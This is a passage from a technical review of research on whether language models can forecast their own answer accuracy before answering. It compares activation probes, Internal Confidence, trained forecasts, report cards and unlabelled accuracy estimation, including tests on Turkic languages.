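On trivia, the assessor predicted success slightly better than the probe did, even though it had no access to the model's activations. On other questions, it lost most of that ability, while the probe kept much of its own. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about whether the model will succeed that the assessor could not learn from the wording of trivia questions.

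The probe's advantage over simply asking the model is less certain. Several of the smaller models stated percentages that were no better than guesses, so they were easy to beat. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, gave more accurate percentages. On arithmetic they reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe, but the probe did much better on cities (0.880 against 0.694) and medals (0.770 against 0.665).

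None of the three methods worked on the maths word problems. The models had to give a final number without writing out any working and solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, so this was an unusual test of mathematical reasoning. Probes trained on the word problems themselves did better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions in the activations.

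Probes trained on maths problems can predict whether a model will answer such problems correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and found an average AUROC of 0.84 across three sets of maths problems. A classifier based on the words in each problem reached 0.64, and one based on length reached 0.61.

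Longer reasoning made the forecast harder. Moving GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% and lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the activations still held some of the signal. But these activations come from the end of the question, before the model starts reasoning, and they may hold little information about whether a long solution will go wrong halfway through.

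Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt told them to answer in a set format. The probe gave those questions lower scores than the ones the models answered wrongly. The researchers suggest that the probe also captures a kind of confidence. But they had counted these replies as wrong answers when training the probe, so some of its success may come from recognising questions the model was about to decline.

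### Internal Confidence, a forecast without training

A probe needs graded answers, which may be scarce in a low-resource language or a narrow specialist field. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Internal Confidence that doesn't need them. The prompt contains the question and tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. The model never writes the reply. Instead, the software takes the scores y and n that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and converts them into a probability:

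P(Yes) = e^y ÷ (e^y + e^n)

A model normally computes such scores only from its last layer. Internal Confidence applies the same calculation to every layer and to several of the final tokens, then takes a weighted average of all the results:

Internal Confidence = Σ over tokens Σ over layers (weight × P(Yes) at that token and layer)

The last layer and last token get the most weight, and the weights shrink quickly with distance from them. A layer one step back gets 37% as much weight as the last layer, and a layer two steps back gets about 2%. The idea is that earlier layers may contain useful information that the last one has lost, and that an average is steadier than any single value.

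This table shows AUROC for Internal Confidence, with plain P(Yes) from the last layer and token in brackets.

| Model | Trivia | Science facts | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.61 (0.61) | 0.54 (0.53) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.58 (0.58) | 0.66 (0.53) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 (0.68) | 0.63 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.55) |

Averaging helped the two larger models on trivia and mathematics and made little difference elsewhere. A baseline that involves no self-evaluation adds up the improbability the model assigns to each token of the question, so longer questions tend to get higher totals. Its AUROCs on the mathematics word problems were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.66, about the same as Internal Confidence for the larger models and clearly better for Phi. Internal Confidence may therefore add little to what the length and wording of such problems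 already indicate.

The method's main strength is speed. For Qwen on the word problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while eight post-answer methods took between 9.8 and 180.6 seconds because they needed at least one written answer. Its AUROC was 0.668, close to the best post-answer score of 0.685. The gap was wider on factual questions, where the best post-answer score was 0.781 on trivia, compared with 0.719 for this method, and 0.715 on science, compared with 0.626.

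Chen and colleagues tested two ways of using the forecast to save computation on trivia questions. In one test, Phi answered from memory when its Internal Confidence was above a cut-off and otherwise received web search results. In the other, it passed low-confidence questions to a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. A higher cut-off sends more questions to search or to the larger model. In both tests, some cut-offs avoided some of these searches or calls without reducing accuracy.

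Finding such a cut-off in a new domain could be difficult, because the percentages are unreliable. Llama's calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on the word problems, 0.25 on trivia and 0.67 on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. The last figure is probably so high because the probability of "Yes" stayed high on questions that the model mostly got wrong. If so, the forecast failed to reflect most of a large drop in competence. The standard settings didn't suit the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, so the researchers used 100 graded questions to choose which layer and token to centre the average on. This meant that the method needed training data for TruthfulQA.

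### What a probe may be reading

A forecast can succeed by tracking anything that tends to accompany right answers, so whether it also works in an unfamiliar language or field depends on what it tracks.

The probe may be responding to familiar names. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe for Mistral 7B gave some of its highest scores to the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which the model got right, and of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, which it got wrong by ten years. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a possible mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, to look for features that respond to names. Some were active almost only for basketball players, films, songs and cities that the model had facts about, and others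 almost only for those it didn't. For example, one feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* cautions that a model may not use a signal that a probe can find. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they raised the "unknown name" feature in the smallest Gemma model, it refused almost every question about unfamiliar names and also one about a well-known basketball player. When they raised the "known name" feature, it invented details about a player who doesn't exist. These features therefore influence whether the model attempts an answer. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact, as the Milne example shows.

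The question's topic is another candidate. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to Llama and was too small to store many facts. It still reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, in part because Llama was mostly right on some topics and mostly wrong on others. Question format also helped, since a guess between two options is often right.

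Seo and colleagues then tested the forecasts on topics that were absent from training. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, the results changed as follows:

| Forecast for Llama 3 8B | Topics mixed | New topics only |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Small encoder, question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The probe lost about half of its advantage over chance, so much of its original score came from recognising topics. Its lead over the encoder grew, which suggests that it also used information specific to Llama. A much simpler signal did not weaken on new topics. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and measured how strongly it favoured its most likely first tokens, which gave an AUROC of 0.69 with mixed topics and 0.73 on new ones. This measure falls between a forecast and post-answer confidence, because the model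 hasn't written anything but has already computed probabilities for possible answers.

A probe that detects only a question's topic can still be useful. If a model is worse at law than at geography, the probe can correctly lower its forecast for legal questions. It needs graded legal questions in its training data to do so, and it won't show which legal questions the model will get wrong.

Prompt length is easier to rule out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. The procedure first subtracts the part of each activation that rises or falls in proportion to prompt length. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

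It is harder to separate a model's own ability from the general difficulty of a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Probes recovered the ranking of problems by human difficulty well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but were worse at recovering the ranking by the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did. This suggests the probes detected more than what people find hard, although they could still be detecting what all language models find hard.

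Kadavath and colleagues ran a more direct test with two models of the same size and design that had learned from different text. They compared the forecasts on trivia questions that only one of the two usually got right:

| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average forecast | 46% | 41% |
| Model B's average forecast | 41% | 48% |

Each model's forecast was higher for the questions it could answer itself, but only by 5 to 7 points. General difficulty cannot explain this, because the two models' forecasts differ on which questions are easier. Because the effect is small, it is unclear how much special access a model has to its own abilities.

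Another test keeps the question the same but adds source material to the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. When the prompt also included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78%, although its training had included no such articles. The forecast therefore depends on more than the question's topic or difficulty.

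Translating a question is a similar test. A probe that relied on names, topic or general difficulty would give the question about the same score in English and Yoruba, so it would miss the model's drop in competence.

### Moving a probe to another field

Probes usually transfer better within a field than between fields. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transferred reasonably well between datasets of the same kind, especially in mathematics, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. Training on varied questions helps probes transfer. Of the datasets Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried, general trivia produced the probes that transferred best, while the directions learned from narrow datasets often had little in common. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studied signals of correctness in 11 models, though not only before they answered,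 also found that probes transferred only when trained on several datasets together.

A probe may rank new kinds of questions well even though its cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail" does not transfer. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on the city questions, but with the cut-off that worked best on trivia, it classified them with an accuracy of 50.0%, no better than chance. Nearly all the city questions must therefore have fallen on the same side of the cut-off. A probe trained on city questions, with its own cut-off, reached 77.4%. The unreliable cut-off is a serious weakness for detecting a drop in competence, because a shift in all the scores may reflect the new kind of question rather than a change in the model's accuracy.

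Post-answer probes have the same problem. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that they did well on familiar data but largely failed to generalise beyond it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) aimed to accept answers without human review while keeping 95% of the accepted ones correct. A classifier that read the model's activations could accept most answers at that accuracy on the datasets it had trained on, but only about a fifth on new ones. With the original cut-off, fewer than 95% of the accepted answers on the new datasets were correct.

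## Training the forecast and supplying a record of past results

Developers can train a model to give more accurate percentages for its chance of answering correctly, or put a summary of its past results in the prompt. Both methods need graded answers, as do probes, which read a forecast from the model's activations. In languages, dialects or fields where graded answers are scarce, the two methods help only if what the model learns from familiar questions carries over to unfamiliar ones.

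### Different targets before and after the answer

CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues developed, trains a reasoning model to give two percentages in every reply. The model writes a forecast, reasons, answers, and then writes its confidence in that answer. The training is a form of reinforcement learning: the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward than the others more likely in future. Each percentage earns a reward of its own:

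forecast reward = 1 − (forecast − share of attempts that were right)²

confidence reward = 1 − (confidence − result of this attempt)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training also rewards right answers, because otherwise the model could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The target for all eight forecasts is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The target for its confidence after answering is 100% on the three right attempts and 0% on the five wrong ones.

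The model makes its forecast before it reasons, so the forecast can't reflect whether that particular attempt will go well. The table compares two of the eight attempts and shows the score each forecast would get under either target.

| Attempt | Reward if the target is 37.5% | Reward if the target is this attempt's result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 90%, answer right | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Forecast 37.5%, answer wrong | 1.00 | 0.86 |

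If the target is the attempt's own result, the overconfident forecast scores higher because the attempt happened to succeed. Over many attempts this luck averages out, and 37.5% is the best forecast under either target. Training the forecast on single results therefore mainly adds noise.

The wrong training target does more harm to confidence stated after the answer than to a forecast made before it. If the target were 37.5% for both right and wrong answers, training would not reward the model for detecting a mistake in its reasoning. When the target is the attempt's result, a model that gives 90% confidence to right answers and 10% to wrong ones scores 0.99 every time, while one that always gives 37.5% scores 0.77 on average.

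Finlay and colleagues tested this by swapping the two targets. The swap made post-answer confidence less well calibrated on every test outside mathematics. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the calibration error (ECE) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.025 to 0.143. On mathematics, the swap slightly lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model. These scores all measure confidence after answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether the matched target improves the forecast made before answering.

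The forecast was also harder to train. All attempts at a problem share one forecast target, so their forecast rewards differ little, while the rewards for right and wrong answers differ a lot and dominate training. In early runs, the forecasts collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training only the forecast for the first 400 of 500 steps in the 7B model and the first 100 of 500 in the 30B model.

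### Forecasts outside mathematics

Both models trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested them on other subjects and reported the average forecast separately for questions the model got right and wrong. Weighting those averages by accuracy gives the overall forecast for each test:

| Test | 7B: accuracy | 7B: average forecast | 30B: accuracy | 30B: average forecast |
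|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 75% | 82% | 93% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63% | 59% | 57% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38% | 52% | 58% | 89% |
| Harder factual questions (SimpleQA) | 5% | 37% | 5% | 88% |

The smaller model's forecasts fell along with its accuracy, though not always far enough. From mathematics to trivia, accuracy fell 15 points and the forecast fell 16. From mathematics to science, accuracy fell 40 points and the forecast 23, and from mathematics to the harder factual questions in SimpleQA, accuracy fell 73 points and the forecast 38. The forecasts might have fallen partly because the model recognised that a question wasn't mathematics. That can't be the whole explanation, because the forecast was also 22 points lower on SimpleQA than on trivia, and both consist of short factual questions.

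The larger model's average forecast fell by less than 6 points between mathematics and SimpleQA, although its accuracy fell by 77. It also gave nearly the same forecast to the SimpleQA questions it got right (87.8% on average) as to those it got wrong (87.6%). One possible reason is its shorter period of training on forecasts alone, but the two models also differ in design and learning rate, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

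The larger model estimated its own performance much better after answering. Its average confidence fell by 24 points between mathematics and science, matching the drop in its competence, and by 38 points on SimpleQA. CALIBER's published scores include the lowest ECE of all the methods compared on both GPQA and trivia, for both models, but they are for this later estimate and provide little evidence about the forecasts.

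A method that trains only a forecast, with no confidence rating afterwards, also transferred poorly. Its AUROC in the 30B model was 0.495 on trivia and 0.487 on SimpleQA, no better than guessing. In the 7B model it was 0.606 and 0.557.

### A report card in the prompt

A model can use a record of its results without any training if the record is in the prompt. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, tested this with 11 open models, from 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, and five sets of questions: medical exams (MedQA), factual knowledge (LongFact), competition mathematics (AIME 2024), scientific programming (SciCode) and undergraduate exams (MMLU-Pro). The procedure has four steps:

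1. Each model answers the questions, and another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, grades every answer "great", "ok" or "bad". This judge sees any reference answer the dataset provides and all the models' answers side by side.
2. For each model, the researchers find its most common grade on each set of questions.
3. They write these grades into a report card, with sentences such as "your ability to diagnose medical conditions is great". The undergraduate exam also gets separate grades for subjects such as law and physics.
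4. The model reads its card and a new question, and predicts in one word which grade its answer would get.

The six models without reasoning had to make this prediction before producing any part of an answer, so their predictions are pre-answer forecasts. The other five are reasoning models and could have worked out an answer before predicting. Ashley and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) four of the small models to predict their grades without a card.

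The table shows the cards of those four models and the average change in the share of correct predictions across the five sets. The baseline is a prediction made with no card and no further training.

| Model | Medicine | Facts | Maths | Code | Exams | Change with card | Change with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | −10 points | −2 points |
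| Llama 3.2 1B | bad | ok | bad | bad | bad | +55 points | +52 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | great | great | bad | bad | bad | +7 points | +24 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | great | ok | bad | bad | great | 0 points | +7 points |

Both methods had their best results, 55 and 52 points, with Llama 3.2 1B. Across all 11 models, the card improved predictions by about 13 points on average, but three models gained nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the judge, had the second-largest gain, at 37 points.

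Llama 3.2 1B's answers were most often graded "bad" on four of the five sets, so it could make most of its gain by predicting "bad" for nearly everything. That would be a good group-level forecast, but the researchers report no AUROC, which would show whether the predictions separate good answers from bad ones within a set. Some figures also rest on very few questions. The gain of 91 points on competition mathematics comes from about eight test questions, and the comparison score without a card comes from 22 other questions.

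An accurate average still helps a model predict a drop in competence. Llama 3.2 3B's card shows that it is good at medical questions and bad at competition mathematics, a difference that small models without a card often fail to predict. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models had to learn from their wins and losses one at a time, whereas a card gives them a summary at the start.

### A field that is missing from the card

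Ashley and colleagues used three quarters of each question set to draw up the cards and the remaining quarter to test them. The test questions were new, but they all came from sets that the cards already graded. The fine-tuned models were trained and tested on the same five sets, split the same way. None of these results shows how well a card works in a field it has no entry for.

In such a field, the model has to rely on the entry that seems closest. Given a medical question in Yoruba, a model whose card rates it as great at diagnosis may forecast a great answer, even though it earned that grade in English. The card could then be worse than no record, because it would raise the model's confidence with a grade that doesn't apply. A simple test would be to remove one entry from the card and see whether the forecasts for that field get worse, but the experiments don't include this test.

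Adding an entry for Yoruba would help only if the card gave more than the most common grade. Suppose 90% of a model's English answers are "great" but only 50% of its Yoruba answers are, with the rest split between "ok" and "bad". The card would list "great" for both languages, whereas percentages would show the 40-point drop.

The grades also have to be right. The card often failed to help on scientific programming, and Ashley and colleagues suspect that the judge wasn't good enough at the subject to grade the answers. A judge that is poor at Yoruba would have the same problem grading answers in Yoruba.

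### Training on some fields and testing on others

Earlier research suggested that training might carry over to new fields, though it tested estimates made after answering rather than before. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned small open models to estimate whether a finished answer was right. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat simpler methods, and using 20,000 was only slightly better. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the estimates worked about as well there as in other subjects. They also worked when the format changed from open questions to multiple choice, and somewhat less well in the other direction.

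Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether trained confidence estimates transfer, both when given before the answer and when given after it. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. For each training question, they took ten answers from the model and measured their consistency, the share that agreed with the most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that level of consistency were right. For example, if the model gave the same answer eight times out of ten, and answers that consistent were right 35% of the time, it learned to state a confidence of about 35%.

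In a separate task, the model was given two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to get right, then answer both. This choice is a forecast, but it ranks the two questions instead of giving a percentage. The researchers trained the model to choose the question on which its answers had been more consistent.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini in three fields that were absent from training. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model had chosen the question it got right, counting only pairs in which it got exactly one right. Guessing would score 0.50.

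| New field | After answering: AUROC | After answering: ECE | Before answering: right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| Medicine | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.80 |
| Law | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.66 |

The confidence the model gave after answering became better at separating right from wrong answers in all three fields, but its calibration got worse on misconceptions. The improvement was much larger in the fields the model trained on. When it trained on all three together, the ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The starting figure was so high partly because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which the model always gave the same answer, which left a harder set.

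The choices made before answering improved by 0.05 on average (95% interval 0.01 to 0.09), with a large gain in medicine and none in law. This is modest, uneven evidence that a trained forecast carries over to a new field. Both questions in each pair came from the same field, so a model could get better at picking the easier of two legal questions without learning that it is worse at law than at trivia. Pairing a question in English with one in Yoruba would directly test whether a model can make this kind of comparison across languages.

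Learning to give better confidence estimates after answering didn't reliably make models better at choosing between questions beforehand, nor did learning to choose reliably improve their confidence estimates. The tasks differ in both format and timing, so either difference could be the reason.

Training on both tasks together helped more broadly. In GPT-4.1-mini, it improved post-answer confidence in the new fields and made the model's choices between questions agree more closely with its consistency. It also improved post-answer confidence in Llama 3.1 70B, but that model's choices agreed less closely with its consistency than after training on the choice task alone.

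### Whether a model has special access to its own abilities

All of these methods could work without self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a person who speaks only English and whose friend Alice dabbles in many languages. With a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language, the person can recognise a language by its sound and look up how likely she is to make a mistake, without understanding the language or knowing how Alice thinks.

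The researchers tested how much a trained estimate works like a record of past results. They replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels of whether the model had been right, so the only pattern left to learn was which questions it tended to get right. The resulting estimates were surprisingly good, about as good as a probe's, but clearly worse than estimates trained on the real answers. The researchers also found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

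Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, directly tested whether a model can predict its own correctness before answering. They recorded which questions Llama 3.1 8B got right on MMLU, a broad set of English exam questions, and trained two predictors on that record. One was built from Llama itself and the other from Qwen2.5 7B, a similar-sized model from another company. Each was given only the question and predicted whether Llama would get it right. The Llama-based predictor was correct 69.35% of the time and the Qwen-based one 69.0%.

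Llama's lead over Qwen is about a dozen of the roughly 3,500 test questions. It should have been larger if Llama had useful information about its own abilities that Qwen lacked. A predictor's performance seems to depend much more on what it learned from the record than on which model it was built from.

Accuracy is a blunt measure here, though. Llama got about 66% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would have scored 66%, and both predictors beat that by only about 3 points. For Gemma 3 27B, which was right on 78.8% of the questions, the predictor built from Gemma scored 79.1% and those built from two other large models scored 78.4%. All three were about as good as predicting success every time. AUROC gives more room for a difference to appear:

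| Model whose success is predicted | AUROC, predicted by itself | AUROC, predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5 72B) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama 3 70B) |

Self-prediction did better in two of the four cases and worse in the other two. Its average lead was 0.01, and with this many questions each score is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. Special access may exist, but it added very little in this test. Kadavath and colleagues also found a small difference when two models forecast their success on the same questions.

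Xiao and colleagues also compared models without any extra training, apparently on finished answers. Qwen3 8B was the best at judging the answers of all five models tested, including its own. When the answer is visible, a model with more knowledge of the subject can check it, whichever model wrote it.

They used this finding to build a Generalized Correctness Model, a single predictor trained on the records of eight models. The table compares its AUROC in predicting Llama 3.1 8B's success with that of a predictor trained only on Llama's record. Both predictors were built from Qwen3 8B.

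| What the predictor sees | Llama's record only | Records of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| The question and the chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| The question and the full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Only the top row shows forecasts made before answering. The lower rows show how much easier prediction becomes once there is an answer to inspect, and even the answer's wording helps. In every row, adding the results of seven other models improved the predictions for Llama. This made the record eight times as large, but the extra examples could help only because the models tend to fail on the same questions.

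This is also the main reason for caution about the finding on self-knowledge. On English exam questions, most of what can be predicted may be general difficulty, which any model can learn from a record. In some other languages, abilities differ more between models. In Tamil, for example, Du and colleagues found that models built on Qwen3.8 lost far more accuracy than the others, so a combined record from the other models would badly underestimate their drop. Special access would be most useful in a case like this, especially for a model with no record in Tamil, but the experiments don't cover it.

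These results also do not show that a model's activations contain no information specific to that model. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested generally transferred better to new kinds of questions than a predictor that saw only the text. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, compared two language models that had both learned from thousands of graded answers to the same kind of question. Knowledge from inside the model may be redundant when such a record is available, but it could still matter when there is none.

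Xiao and colleagues trained the Generalized Correctness Model on exam questions and applied it to finished trivia answers. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896. But its percentages were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023 for the trivia predictor. Adjusting them using 5% of the trivia data, or about 700 graded answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

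## Estimating accuracy on a whole group of questions without an answer key

Probes, trained forecasts and report cards all depend on graded answers. But a hospital could collect thousands of patients' questions in Yoruba and have nobody to grade a chatbot's replies. Unlabelled questions like these, which come without correct answers, can still be used to forecast the chatbot's accuracy on the whole group.

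### Averaging the forecasts

The simplest method is to average the model's item-level forecasts over the new questions:

estimated accuracy = sum of the forecasts ÷ number of questions

The error in this estimate equals the model's overconfidence on the group, and it can be large. On a set of hard factual questions, the larger of the two models that Finlay and colleagues trained gave an average forecast, before answering, of an 88% chance of being correct, but it got only 5% of the questions right.

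Subtracting the model's overconfidence on graded English questions from its Yoruba average corrects the estimate only if overconfidence is the same in both languages.

Overconfidence usually grows outside English. In the post-answer tests by Du and colleagues, it was higher in 301 of 325 combinations of model and language. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9, so the corrected average would miss nearly half of the drop. The method would have worked on reasoning questions, where accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, but on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3.

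### Counting the questions above a cut-off

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting confident answers instead of averaging. Their method has two steps:

1. On graded questions from the familiar domain, find the cut-off at which the share of questions above it equals the model's accuracy.
2. Apply the same cut-off to the unlabelled questions. The share above it is the estimated accuracy.

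Suppose a model answers ten English questions, gets eight right, and then answers ten Yoruba questions that nobody has graded:

| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 92, 90, 84, 80 | 97, 95, 93, 91, 88, 86, 85, 83, 82, 80 |
| Average confidence | 92.5% | 88% |
| Questions above 87% | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | unknown |

Eight English questions have confidences above a cut-off of 87%, matching the eight right answers. Five Yoruba questions are above the same cut-off, so the estimated accuracy for Yoruba is 50%. Plain averaging gives 88%, and averaging with the English correction gives 75.5%. Counting shows a much larger drop here because many of the Yoruba confidences have fallen from just above the cut-off to just below it, which barely changes the average.

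The eight English questions above the cut-off need not be the eight that the model got right. The errors only have to cancel:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (wrong answers above the cut-off − right answers below it) ÷ number of questions

Step 1 makes the two counts equal in English, and the method assumes they stay equal in Yoruba. Confident mistakes break this assumption. If the model would have answered five of ten Yoruba questions correctly, but misreads two of those five and stays just as confident, its accuracy falls from 50% to 30% while the estimate remains 50%.

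Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. Their score was entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The table shows the average error in percentage points after they calibrated each classifier on familiar data.

| New data | Averaging | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| New collections of ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
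| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |

Counting beat averaging in all four rows, but its error nearly tripled in the last row, where the familiar categories contained subtypes absent from training. An unfamiliar language or medical subspecialty probably resembles that row more than the first.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. Without an answer key, a method has only the questions and the model's confidence to go on, and these are compatible with many different sets of correct answers. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about what has changed. If only the mix of questions differs, reweighting the English results by how common each kind of question is in the new set gives the right accuracy. A different reweighting is needed if only the frequency of each correct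 answer differs. In their example, the two calculations give different accuracies from identical data, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

### Counting and averaging with language models

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tried the counting method on nine open language models and ten sets of science and mathematics questions. They measured entropy over the tokens of each written answer, so these estimates can only be made after the model answers. Of the 17 scores they tested, the best was the highest entropy anywhere in the answer. Its typical error was 8 points, compared with 20 for the worst score.

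They also trained a classifier on several entropy statistics and averaged its predictions over each new set of questions to estimate accuracy on that set. Some of these estimates were close even when the classifier barely separated right answers from wrong ones within the set, because its errors on individual questions cancelled out.

The classifier's accuracy depended mainly on its training questions. When it was trained on one set of graded questions, its typical error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. With four sets, the error was 6 to 16 points. Errors were lowest when the model had got roughly 40% to 65% of the training questions right. A model that gets 90% of English questions right would give the classifier few wrong answers to learn from, so a classifier trained only on English questions may be poor at estimating the model's accuracy in a language where the model often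 fails. The experiment varied the subject and difficulty of the questions but not their language.

Another option is to use evidence other than the model's own confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the tested model's outputs become less reliable as the distribution shift grows, and adds signals from a second, more general model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers in place of an answer key. When the method learned its correction on one group of languages and applied it to another, the calibration error (ECE) of post-answer confidence was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. However, the method's statistical guarantee does not hold when the languages change.

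### Eleven models on Turkic languages

In *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, Galyukshev and Alimova (2026) report the most direct test of forecasting a model's accuracy in a new language. They tested 11 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four-option multiple-choice questions in English, Russian and 12 Turkic varieties. The Turkic varieties were Azerbaijani, Karakalpak, Tatar and Turkish in one script each, and Crimean Tatar, Kazakh, Uyghur and Uzbek in two scripts each. Average accuracy was 75.7% in English, 66.2% in Russian and 41.0% across the Turkic varieties.

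Their forecast combines three numbers for each model and language:

- **Tokenizer coverage.** A tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens. The researchers divided the spread of token lengths by the average number of tokens per word. The result is high when the tokenizer has long tokens for common words and low when it chops most words into fragments.
- **Variability of entropy.** The model wrote a short answer to each of roughly 130 to 220 questions. The researchers calculated the average entropy of each answer and then its standard deviation across questions.
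- **An anchor.** This is the model's average accuracy in English and Russian, which shows how capable it is in general.

A linear regression predicted accuracy from these numbers. To test it, Galyukshev and Alimova fitted the regression to 13 varieties, predicted accuracy on the 14th, and repeated this for each variety. They scored the predictions on questions they had not used to calculate the entropy. The baseline prediction for each variety was the model's average accuracy on the other 13.

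| Forecast | Variance in accuracy explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44% | 11.1 points |
| Variability of entropy only | 23% | 13.2 points |
| Tokenizer coverage and anchor | 73% | 8.1 points |
| All three | 75% | 7.7 points |

The entropy feature is computed from generated answers of up to 64 tokens, so the full forecast is partly a post-answer estimate. But that feature adds only two percentage points of explained variance. Without it, the method is a true pre-answer forecast that requires no answers in the new language, only the text of some questions and the model's scores in English and Russian. It also transfers better to new models. When the researchers held out a whole model instead of a language, the forecast explained 67% of the variance without entropy and 55% with it.

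The study's hypothesis was that a model processes a language it knows well consistently, so greater variability should go with lower accuracy. The entropy results fit this hypothesis. Accuracy was lower where entropy varied more, and the standard deviation of entropy predicted accuracy better than the average did in all five model families, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. However, accuracy was higher where token length varied more, probably because a tokenizer that covers a language well has long tokens as well as short ones.

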